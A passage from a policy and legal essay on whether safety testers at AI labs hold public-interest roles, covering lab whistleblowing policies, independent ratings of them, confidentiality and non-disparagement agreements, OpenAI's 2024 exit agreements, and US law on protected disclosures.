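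Public reliance is easier to show. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, and labs often release system cards describing a new model's abilities and safety tests. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the labs' frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, report that Californian and EU rules now cover standards for evaluating models, among other matters. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them. A tester at Mistral might do the same work as one at Anthropic, but the public would have been told much less about it.

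Access to information about risks depends on what the company withholds and when outsiders test its systems. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, while the public version may leave out trade secrets and details that could help someone cause harm. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, so for a while only insiders could have noticed a problem.

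### Applying the test to seven jobs

| Job | Judges risk to outsiders | Independent of commercial aims | Company cites the judgment publicly | Access outsiders lack | Public-interest role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluator | Yes | Usually | Yes, where the lab has a published framework | Yes | Clearly |
| Alignment researcher | Only when assessing particular models | Usually | If the assessment goes into a published report | Yes | Sometimes |
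| Member of an internal safety board | Yes | Depends on the member's other duties | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Policy researcher | Sometimes | Often not | Sometimes | Varies | Rarely |
| In-house lawyer | Rarely | No | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Engineer improving performance | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Contracted outside tester | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partial | Yes, for what the tester can see |

A dangerous-capability evaluator assesses whether a model could help someone make a weapon. At a lab with a published framework, this job clearly includes judging the public interest. Anthropic's experts, for example, assess the risk and draft the conclusions. A lab might object that testers only supply evidence for executives to judge, but that would be true only of a technician who runs a test and passes on the score.

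Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. A researcher who examines whether a particular model deceives its users, for a report that the company will publish, is judging a risk to those users, whereas one who invents a better training method is improving the product, even if the method makes it safer. Many people do both kinds of work, and they have the duties of a public-interest role only when assessing risks.

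Members of safety boards judge risk almost by definition, but some of them also have products to launch. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to release models. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative, names the officer at the time as Jared Kaplan, a founder of the company. A founder has a great deal of money at stake in the outcome, but the officer shares the final decision with the chief executive and so is less likely than a tester to be overruled. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are better placed to be independent. They have no financial stake in the company, can eventually choose most of its board, and can demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

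Policy researchers who help a lab argue for or against legislation are advocates, and nobody should expect them to set aside their employer's interests. But Anthropic also promises to identify the most worrying ways a model could help a skilled team develop new chemical or biological weapons, and to share this work with policymakers. An employee who writes that analysis has a public-interest role, even if their job title includes "policy".

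In-house lawyers see a lot of sensitive evidence, but their job is to serve the company's interests. The legal profession's disclosure rules apply to them whether or not the lab has told the public about their work.

An engineer who makes models faster or more capable has access to information about risks but little other basis for a public-interest role. OpenAI asks everybody who works for it to raise safety concerns, but that doesn't give every employee such a role, just as asking all staff to report fires doesn't make them fire inspectors. An engineer who happens to see alarming results is in the same position as any other employee.

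Anthropic notes that the employees who receive unredacted Risk Reports will be able to object if the public version omits too much. Because the company cites this as a safeguard, even an engineer who receives the full reports has a small public-interest role, limited to judging the redactions.

Outside testers have the strongest claim to independence, although the Future of Life Institute warns that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind may weaken it. It is less clear that they have enough access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first organisations to assess the company's models from inside. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)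 reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Outside testers can't be expected to warn the public about results they never saw, so the public has to rely more on employees for warnings when testers' access is limited.

### What happens when managers overrule a safety judgment

Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published whistleblowing policies when the Future of Life Institute compared the nine companies. OpenAI published its first in October 2024 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. Anthropic published its policy in December 2025, and it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind and Meta gave the institute some details of their policies in a survey, and Meta said it was developing a procedure for AI risks. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one company sent the AI Whistleblower Initiative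 a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign asking companies to publish their policies. The initiative declined to name the company.

Suppose the tester works at OpenAI. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an employee who can't resolve a safety concern through ordinary discussion may take it to the Compliance team or its anonymous line. Compliance consults people who know the subject and may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may also conclude that the right people are already dealing with the decision. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation" and is meant to check whether the right decision makers have enough information. Because the tester's managers have read the results, Compliance could close the matter without anyone reconsidering whether the danger is tolerable.

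OpenAI responds more fully to an allegation of misconduct. An investigator gathers documents and interviews those involved, and OpenAI normally updates the person who complained within 30 days. Intentional violations of its AI safety policies count as misconduct, but an honest misjudgment of a risk does not. The tester could therefore get an investigation by credibly alleging that managers knowingly broke OpenAI's safety framework, but arguing that they had underestimated the danger would lead only to the informal review.

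The policy also includes something close to a duty to defer. OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether it rested on good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for most staff, and OpenAI adds that safety concerns still need to be raised. But it is poor guidance for a tester, because well-meaning managers who badly want to release a product can misjudge a risk even after debating it at length.

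At Anthropic, the tester's objection would have a better chance of reaching the board. Anthropic collects internal feedback on each Risk Report. After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, they must send the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whether or not they agree with it. But Anthropic does not produce a Risk Report for every new model. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but its promise to forward feedback applies to Risk Reports, so the board might read the objection months after the release.

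Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of the policy is of limited use to the tester, because the policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they consider the tester's finding and reject it, they have followed the policy, and the tester has no breach to report. For actual breaches, staff can report anonymously and choose who receives the report, and a complaint about the officer can go to a member of the board. The company promises to investigate promptly and to protect people who report from retaliation.

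Employees of both companies may take concerns to the authorities. OpenAI's staff can do so without telling the company first, and its policy lists regulators, the police, Congress and the California attorney general among the authorities they can contact. The policy gives media leaks as an example of misconduct. It mentions protection for public disclosure only in an appendix on the European Union, where the law allows it in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

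OpenAI's policy is less clear about outside evaluators. OpenAI has invited METR to assess its models, but METR is not a government body, so the freedom to approach an "outside authority" does not obviously cover talking to it. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three dismissed safety employees alleged the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this.

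### How independent reviewers rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing arrangements out of 10 on 29 items, which it grouped into five categories. Alibaba Cloud and Mistral each averaged 0.5, while DeepSeek and Z.ai scored nothing. The other five companies did better:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
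| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The order of the top three means very little. OpenAI got no points for anonymous two-way communication, although under its policy Compliance can talk to anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports finding no such channel in the policy. Removing those points would cancel the gain. Google's score depends largely on the company's survey answers, so an employee's lawyer could not look up the policy behind it.

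The low scores are more informative because they concern appeals, which an overruled tester needs. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero for letting people appeal against the outcome of an investigation, and Google scored five. AIWI also found that OpenAI's policy has no appeal procedure and gives employees who disagree with Compliance no direct route to the board's safety committee. It still called the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company and judged that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It also warned that where a company's promise not to retaliate goes further than the law, American employees may be unable to enforce it.

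A good policy doesn't guarantee good treatment either. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not lived up to their policies. It relied partly on disputed allegations, and a British tribunal dismissed one of the cases it cites against Google. Before the dismissals at OpenAI, the institute gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+ for governance and accountability as a whole.

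Reporting a concern internally may expose an employee to retaliation. AIWI reports that people who first complained internally account for 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Much of that share reflects where most people begin, since about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers started internally. An employer also has to know about a complaint before it can punish anyone for it. The figures are a good reason to get legal advice before reporting something serious internally, but they don't show that internal reporting is usually a mistake.

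### A real role or only the appearance of one?

Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly overstated, because California requires developers to report some incidents to the state. But the public doesn't see those reports, and the labs control almost everything else that comes out about their staff's findings.

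Only a lab that never advertised its testers' independence can argue that it has created no public-interest roles, on the grounds that testers advise, executives decide, and the company publishes what it likes. When a lab keeps every decision about publication, the role is real for its managers, who get an honest opinion they can use, but it is only an appearance for the public until an unwelcome opinion can reach someone outside management without the managers' permission.

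Anthropic partly meets that condition. Its outside reviewers may not disclose confidential information, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company and of its redactions. Yet Anthropic has to commission such a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model capable of automating AI research. Otherwise it promises only to work towards doing so. OpenAI's programme of embedded assessments has protocols for resolving disputes and for publication, so it could do something similar if the assessors get enough access. The Future of Life Institute found no internal or external audit mechanism in Google DeepMind's framework.

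The company's promises also matter. Anthropic states publicly that its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If they release a model that its experts consider high-risk, the decision may be reckless, but Anthropic has not misled anyone about the assessment as long as its published report includes the experts' view. If Anthropic reports a risk as low when its experts judged it high, it has broken its promise of candour, and the experts have a false assurance to correct.

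Testers' findings also have less effect inside the labs than they once did. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, so an evaluator's finding could oblige it to stop. Anthropic dropped that general commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar pledges. Anthropic may be right about the competition, but a finding that no longer stops a release protects the public mainly by informing people who can respond to it. It therefore matters more whether those people hear of it.

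A lab could address much of this by stating, with each model release, whether the people who assessed the model's risks agreed with the decision to release it. A lab that will not disclose this should not cite the assessors' independence as a reason to trust the release.

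## What confidentiality agreements and employment contracts can bind staff to

A lab that wants to keep a tester's finding private relies mainly on the contract the tester signed. A court might refuse to enforce parts of it, but the tester also made a promise, and people usually ought to keep their promises even when no court would make them.

### Whether a promise of secrecy can hide a danger

If a landlord pays a plumber to keep quiet about a boiler that is leaking carbon monoxide, the tenants still have a claim to a warning, because they took no part in the deal. Two people can agree to change what they owe each other, but not what they owe anyone else. Likewise, signing a confidentiality agreement does not remove any duty the lab's tester already had to strangers.

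The tester's promise still gives the tester a reason for silence, though a serious enough danger can outweigh it. The tester promised to keep the lab's confidential information secret, and most of that information, such as launch dates and research plans, endangers nobody, so the promise was reasonable, even though it happens to cover a bad case. The plumber, by contrast, promised to hide a particular danger, knowing what it was. That is a promise to do wrong, and it binds him no more than a promise to help with a burglary would. If the lab waited until the tester resigned and then offered money for silence about the failed test in particular, it would be asking for something much closer to the plumber's promise. If the danger was as serious as the tester believed, the tester should refuse the money, and would have no duty to stay silent even after accepting it.

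The tester might also argue that nobody can consent to hide a danger that nobody has discovered yet. But that reasoning would also invalidate doctors' promises of secrecy, which would be useless if doctors made them only after learning what a patient had to say. The argument is also weaker for a tester than for most of the lab's staff. An accountant can fairly say that concealing a weapons risk never occurred to them when they took the job, but someone hired to look for such risks must have expected to find some.

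An evaluator may not have expected the lab's response to their findings. Evaluators who joined Anthropic before February 2026, when it dropped its general commitment to pause, agreed to secrecy while the company was promising to act on their worst findings. They knew that a voluntary policy could change, so the change doesn't release them from the agreement. But they can fairly complain that they are now keeping quiet on terms they didn't accept, and the company should weigh that before it relies on the agreement.

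Some secrets should be kept for the public's sake. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the law and AI think tank LawAI, warns that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a competitor's weights by hiring one of that competitor's employees. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. Even a tester who has lost all trust in the managers should keep these things secret, because disclosure would harm the people the tester wants to protect.

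The tester's results contain both sorts of information. The finding that the model gives useful help with a weapon is a warning, but the prompts that produced the help are partly instructions. The tester could reveal the finding and withhold the prompts, but the lab might then deny the claim, and outsiders could not check it. That is another reason to prefer disclosing to a regulator or an outside evaluator, who could examine the prompts in private.

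Someone in a public-interest role has also agreed to judge risks honestly on other people's behalf, which may seem to contradict a secrecy clause. For example, a hotel lifeguard's contract might forbid discussing the hotel's business with guests. On most days the lifeguard can do the job and respect the clause. But if the manager refuses to close the beach during a dangerous current, nobody would think the clause forbids warning the swimmers.

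The lab could object that the tester promised the public nothing, because only the lab told the public about the tests. But the tester took the job knowing that outsiders would rely on the work, just as the lifeguard knew that guests would swim because somebody was watching.

The two promises are therefore compatible when the tester signs the contract, and the tester can keep both as long as the lab reports its findings accurately. They conflict only if the lab conceals a finding and continues to cite the tests. In that case the lab has created the conflict itself and is in a weak position to insist on the clause that suits it. A tester who knew that the lab had done this before has less of an excuse, and should have asked for an exception before signing.

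### What the terms forbid and what a breach costs

A non-disclosure agreement forbids employees from passing on confidential information, which employers often define very broadly. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) cites an estimate that such agreements bind 57% of American employees. It also describes a study by the legal scholars Hrdy and Seaman of contracts that came to light in trade-secret lawsuits. Of these contracts, 97% covered everything the employer considered confidential, 40% made no exception even for public information or the employee's general skills, and nearly all lasted indefinitely. Employers who sue may use harsher contracts than others, so a typical agreement could be milder.

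An employer can dismiss someone who breaks a confidentiality agreement, sue for damages or ask a court to forbid further disclosure. Jeffrey Wigand, a former employee of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, filmed an interview with CBS about the health risks of cigarettes. The company sued successfully to stop him from revealing anything about his time there, and CBS delayed airing the interview for months. Holstead and colleagues point out that news organisations can also be sued for publishing such material, so a secrecy clause can discourage people who never signed it.

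Trade-secret law also applies, even to an employee who signed nothing. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, stealing a trade secret can bring up to ten years in prison. But prosecutors must prove that the offender intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. That would be hard to prove against a tester who warned a newspaper and gained nothing, although the lab could still bring a civil claim.

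A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. A former employee who wrote that a lab's safety tests were too short, citing only the lab's own published reports, would breach the clause without revealing a secret. The clause therefore restricts even people who have an informed opinion but no inside evidence, and it can last long after their knowledge is out of date.

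The penalty can be very large if the contract lets the company take back equity, meaning shares or similar units given as pay. Staff usually earn equity in stages, and the part already earned is called "vested". *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) reports that average for a company of about 4,000 people, so very large awards to a few may raise it well above what most staff receive. For Anthropic, *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives median total pay for engineers of about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of pay coming from equity. At the median, that share would be worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. These figures come from employees who chose to report their pay.

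A company can also put pressure on staff by excluding critics from share sales. People who own shares in a private company often cannot sell them until the company arranges a sale, so a critic who is left out may be unable to sell. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI liquidity*, OpenAI has held at least eight share sales in five years, which paid its employees more than $9 billion. A stock market listing would reduce this pressure, because staff could eventually sell to anybody. Anthropic was preparing for a listing in November 2026, when it filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

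Companies often add new restrictions in an exit agreement, which an employee signs on leaving. An employee who is offered extra money for a promise not to criticise the company can refuse and be no worse off. But if the company threatens to take away vested equity unless they sign, they could lose pay they have already earned by refusing.

A compulsory arbitration clause requires employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator rather than a court. It does not forbid disclosure, but if a tester claimed that the lab had dismissed them for raising a danger, the public and the tester's former colleagues might never learn about the danger or the outcome. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that several federal proposals would ban such clauses for AI whistleblowers' claims when employees sign them before a dispute arises.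 Those proposals were still before Congress in August 2026.

Foreign staff may also depend on their employment contract for the right to live in the country. Ganz and Koch note that many technology workers in the United States aren't citizens, and that those sponsored by an employer can lose their visa with the job. They may then have to fight a legal claim from abroad. This threat exists even if the lab doesn't write it into the contract, and a tester with a family settled in California may fear it more than losing shares. Ganz and Koch recommend letting such people stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that the conduct they disclosed took place.

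### What the courts and statutes refuse to enforce

American law generally lets adults sign away whatever rights they choose, but courts can refuse to enforce a contract that violates an important public policy. LawAI reports that courts sometimes do this when an employer uses a non-disclosure agreement against a legitimate whistleblower. But the whistleblower usually has to speak before finding out whether a judge will enforce the agreement, so even an unenforceable agreement can silence people who can't afford to test it in court.

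The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court documents filed under seal. It applies to contractors and consultants, so it would cover individual outside testers whom a lab hires. Grimes's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a court applying the immunity to a dismissed manager who had disclosed company secrets to her attorney.

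The immunity has two gaps. It covers liability under trade-secret law but doesn't mention breach of contract, so the lab's tester might still need a court to set the confidentiality agreement aside. It also requires the tester to suspect a violation of law, and releasing a dangerous model may be legal. California has narrowed the second gap. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to follow its own safety framework. A tester with good reason to think the managers broke the framework therefore suspects a violation of law and can take the evidence to an official under the immunity, but one who thinks they followed a bad framework cannot.

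The SEC's Rule 21F-17, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, prohibits impeding anyone from communicating directly with the SEC's staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied the rule to unlisted companies as well. Cooley PubCo's *What does it mean to impede a whistleblower's ability to communicate* describes a settled case against a founder of NS8, a privately held technology company, who had limited an employee's computer access after the employee raised a concern. Mondaq's *Has the SEC Put the Proverbial Horse Before the Cart* discusses another settlement, in which the SEC objected to an employer that gave separation pay only to people who declared that they had filed no complaint with a federal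 agency.

National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) discusses doubts that the SEC had the power to adopt the rule. Even if it did, the rule applies only if the tester's worry involves investors. A false statement to investors about a model's danger to the public might be a securities violation, but the danger itself isn't. Labs that sell shares to the public have to make many more statements to investors, so the rule will probably matter more to their staff than it did when the labs were small and private.

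Under California Government Code § 12964.5, non-disparagement clauses and exit agreements also may not stop employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including conduct they have reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. Departing employees must have at least five business days to consult an attorney about the exit agreement. The section doesn't limit who may receive the information, so it could cover disclosure to a journalist. But its examples are harassment and discrimination, and a lab could argue that releasing a model is not an act "in the workplace". Employers may still protect trade secrets and other confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts.

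The other limit, in SB 53, applies to employees in something like a public-interest role, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the California Legislature's *California § 1107.1* (2025), an AI developer covered by the Act may not use a contract to stop such an employee from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the Act. This covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another such employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The list omits conventional explosives, as did an earlier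 draft that LawAI criticised for the omission.

| Limit on secrecy | Who may receive the information | What it must concern | What a lab can still forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Government officials and attorneys, in confidence, or a court under seal | A suspected violation of law | Disclosure of trade secrets to the press or an outside evaluator |
| Rule 21F-17 | SEC staff | A possible securities violation | Disclosure to anyone else |
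| California Government Code | Anyone | Conduct in the workplace that seems unlawful | Disclosure of confidential information about lawful decisions |
| SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, superiors and certain colleagues | Danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the Act | Disclosure to the press or an outside evaluator, and reports of smaller dangers |

A tester with evidence of a grave but lawful danger can therefore take it to the California attorney general regardless of the contract, but has no comparable right to give it to a newspaper. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), an article by two whistleblower lawyers, describes SB 53 as prohibiting agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly, but the statute's list of recipients doesn't include the public. The article also says the proposed federal AI Whistleblower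 Protection Act would override non-disclosure, non-disparagement and arbitration agreements. Ganz and Koch want much stronger laws, but they don't recommend legal protection for public disclosure because they consider it unprecedented in the United States.

Leaving out the press is easier to defend than leaving out evaluators. An organisation like METR, unlike a newspaper, can check a finding, often knows more about the subject than a state official does, and may already have signed its own confidentiality agreement with the lab. Yet under these statutes, a tester who telephones METR is generally no better protected than one who telephones a reporter, unless the lab has authorised the call. This limit matters to staff, especially since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what the company called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers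 in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years and announced his resignation in April 2024. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he revealed in a comment on the online forum LessWrong on 11 May that he had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He believed this would cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth and that news outlets later estimated at $1.7–2 million. He wanted to keep his "ability to criticize the company in the future", though he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

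Kokotajlo pointed out that he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. Although he had been willing to give up most of his wealth to keep the right to express an opinion, he still had no right to publish the evidence behind it.

On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing staff sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity. Outsiders had heard little about the agreement because anyone who complained about it would have breached it. AIWI quotes an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

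OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article, and the next day Sam Altman said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the provisions for taking equity back. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved them. In a memo to current and former staff, OpenAI promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements. It also released former employees from the old clauses, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

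On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, and four of those still worked at OpenAI. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- They should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
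- They should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They should support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
- They should not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle was easy for the companies to accept once the exit agreements had become an embarrassment. The fourth is much harder, because a company that accepted it could no longer enforce secrecy in exactly the cases where it and an employee disagree about danger. The signatories accepted that people should first use a proper anonymous process where one exists, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily, but the employee would still decide when the process has failed. For a tester,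 the second principle is more practical than the fourth, since it would provide a way to report to an independent organisation without involving the press.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and noted that it already had an anonymous line for concerns. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators. Five senators then wrote to Altman about the agreements, but the SEC has announced no action on the complaint.

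OpenAI made its promises mainly because of the publicity. California had already banned exit terms that stop staff from disclosing unlawful acts, but Kokotajlo wanted to criticise conduct that might be legal, and the ban doesn't clearly cover that. LawAI observes that the promises didn't change the law that had let OpenAI propose the agreements.

### What the labs' contracts provide now

Labs generally keep their standard employment contracts private, so outsiders know them mostly from what the companies have said. Labs still normally use confidentiality agreements. OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements, but a negotiated agreement could still include one. Anthropic had used similar clauses in its severance agreements. In July 2024 one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, said that the company had been removing them since 1 June, would not enforce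 the old ones, and would let people who had signed them say so.

AIWI reports that in January 2026 the Future of Life Institute scored companies on whether their secrecy and non-disparagement terms could block safety warnings. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 because it alone had explicitly said that they could not. OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection. Applicants to these five companies can't check the terms before receiving a contract, though a zero doesn't prove that the terms are harsh. California's SB 53 has limited such terms for the staff it covers since the start of 2026, even if their employer has promised nothing.

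None of this gives staff a general right to share confidential results with an outside evaluator. An employee who wants that right would have to negotiate it individually, and a new recruit is in a weak position to do so.

### Whether secrecy clauses silence lawful speech

Labs can point out that their agreements now make exceptions for reports to the authorities. Whether these exceptions free staff to speak depends on whether staff know about them and trust them. Some evidence comes from California, New Jersey and Illinois. Their laws to stop employers from using secrecy clauses to hide certain unlawful conduct at work took effect between January 2019 and January 2020.

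The economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied the effect using millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. They examined how reviews changed after the laws, particularly in industries where secrecy agreements are more common. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), the average rating fell by about 6%, mostly because of firms that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more on their employers' faults but no more on their merits, and they hid their identities less often.

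Much of this speech may have breached the old contracts, so it doesn't show that people had been silent about things they were free to say. Stronger evidence of such silence comes from an earlier version of the study. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) found that work-related complaints to federal agencies also rose. Employers generally had no right to block such complaints even before the new laws, which suggests that the clauses had deterred people from using rights they already had. However, as Sockin and colleagues note, the same laws strengthened protection against retaliation, and some people may have complained because they were less afraid of dismissal.

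Holstead and colleagues studied the laws' effects on press coverage by counting business news articles about 2,293 firms each quarter from 2018 to 2021 and comparing firms headquartered in the three states with firms elsewhere. After the laws, firms in the three states got about 0.24 more articles per quarter than they otherwise would have, or roughly one more a year. The average firm had 3.9 per quarter. Negative articles and coverage of legal issues, crime and social responsibility increased, but positive articles and financial coverage did not. Journalists also cited employees more often. The two groups of firms had followed similar trends in the year before the laws, but because only three states changed their rules, something else that happened in California could account for part of the result.

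Limiting secrecy agreements may have benefits and drawbacks beyond the flow of information. In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that workplace safety improved and firms filled vacancies faster after states limited these agreements. In *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026) found that startups affected by such laws promoted more women but hired fewer and raised less venture capital, apparently because the laws increased their legal risk.

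These studies concern harassment and other misconduct at work, which most employees can recognise without technical knowledge. Judging a disputed test result at an AI lab does take such knowledge, and changing the contract might help less there. In Holstead and colleagues' data, the extra coverage came from firms with many employees, where it is harder to identify who spoke to a journalist. Perhaps a dozen people at a lab know about a particular result, so a tester who spoke to a journalist would be easy to identify whatever the agreement allowed.

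Even so, staff can't use an exception they don't know about. Under the federal act, an employer can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from an employee unless their contract, or a policy it refers to, mentions the trade-secret immunity. SB 53 requires labs to give the staff it covers clear notice of their rights, for example in writing every year. In the same notice, a lab could name an outside evaluator whom testers may contact about an overruled finding and say which details they must leave out.

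## Whom the law protects, and for telling whom

If the lab dismisses the tester for reporting the failed test, the tester will usually have to convince a court that the report was a protected disclosure, meaning one for which the law forbids the employer to punish the employee. People hired to find risks face a particular difficulty here, because some courts have held that "duty speech", the reports an employee makes as part of the normal job, isn't whistleblowing. The lab could argue that warning a manager about the model was part of the tester's job, so whistleblower law doesn't apply.

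The argument has some merit, because testers report risks all year and a lab needs to be able to dismiss one whose reports are careless. If the law protected every report, almost any tester who lost a job could sue. But without protection for duty speech, a lab could also dismiss a tester whose report was accurate but unwelcome.

### Duty speech in government jobs

The leading American case is *Garcetti v. Ceballos*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2006. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, examined a sworn statement that a sheriff's deputy had used to obtain a search warrant. He concluded that it seriously misrepresented the facts and wrote a memo recommending that his office drop the case. His supervisors went ahead with the prosecution. Ceballos said they punished him by reassigning him, transferring him to another courthouse and denying him a promotion. The Court held, five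 to four, that government employees who speak as part of their official duties aren't speaking as citizens, so the First Amendment doesn't protect them from discipline for what they say.

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that an employer may evaluate work it has commissioned, and that judges shouldn't supervise every disagreement inside a government office. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens thought it perverse to give employees a reason to go public before they talk to their superiors. Ceballos might have had a stronger claim if he had sent his criticisms to a newspaper, because writing to newspapers wasn't part of his job.

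In *Lane v. Franks* (2014), the Court limited the rule. Edward Lane, who ran a youth programme at an Alabama college, testified under subpoena that a state legislator had been on the programme's payroll without doing any work. Lane had learned this through his job, but testifying in court was not one of his ordinary duties, so the First Amendment protected his testimony. Speech about something an employee learned at work is therefore not automatically duty speech.

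The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 also protects federal employees who report lawbreaking, gross waste or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The appeals court that heard most of their cases held that the Act didn't cover reports made through normal channels as part of normal duties. Congress reversed that in 2012, but employees who reported as part of their duties also had to prove that the agency acted in reprisal for the report. An amendment of December 2017 confined this requirement to employees whose principal job is to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing. An agency's accountant who reports fraud now only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment, while a full-time investigator, whose work most resembles the tester's, must also prove a retaliatory motive.

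### Duty speech in private jobs

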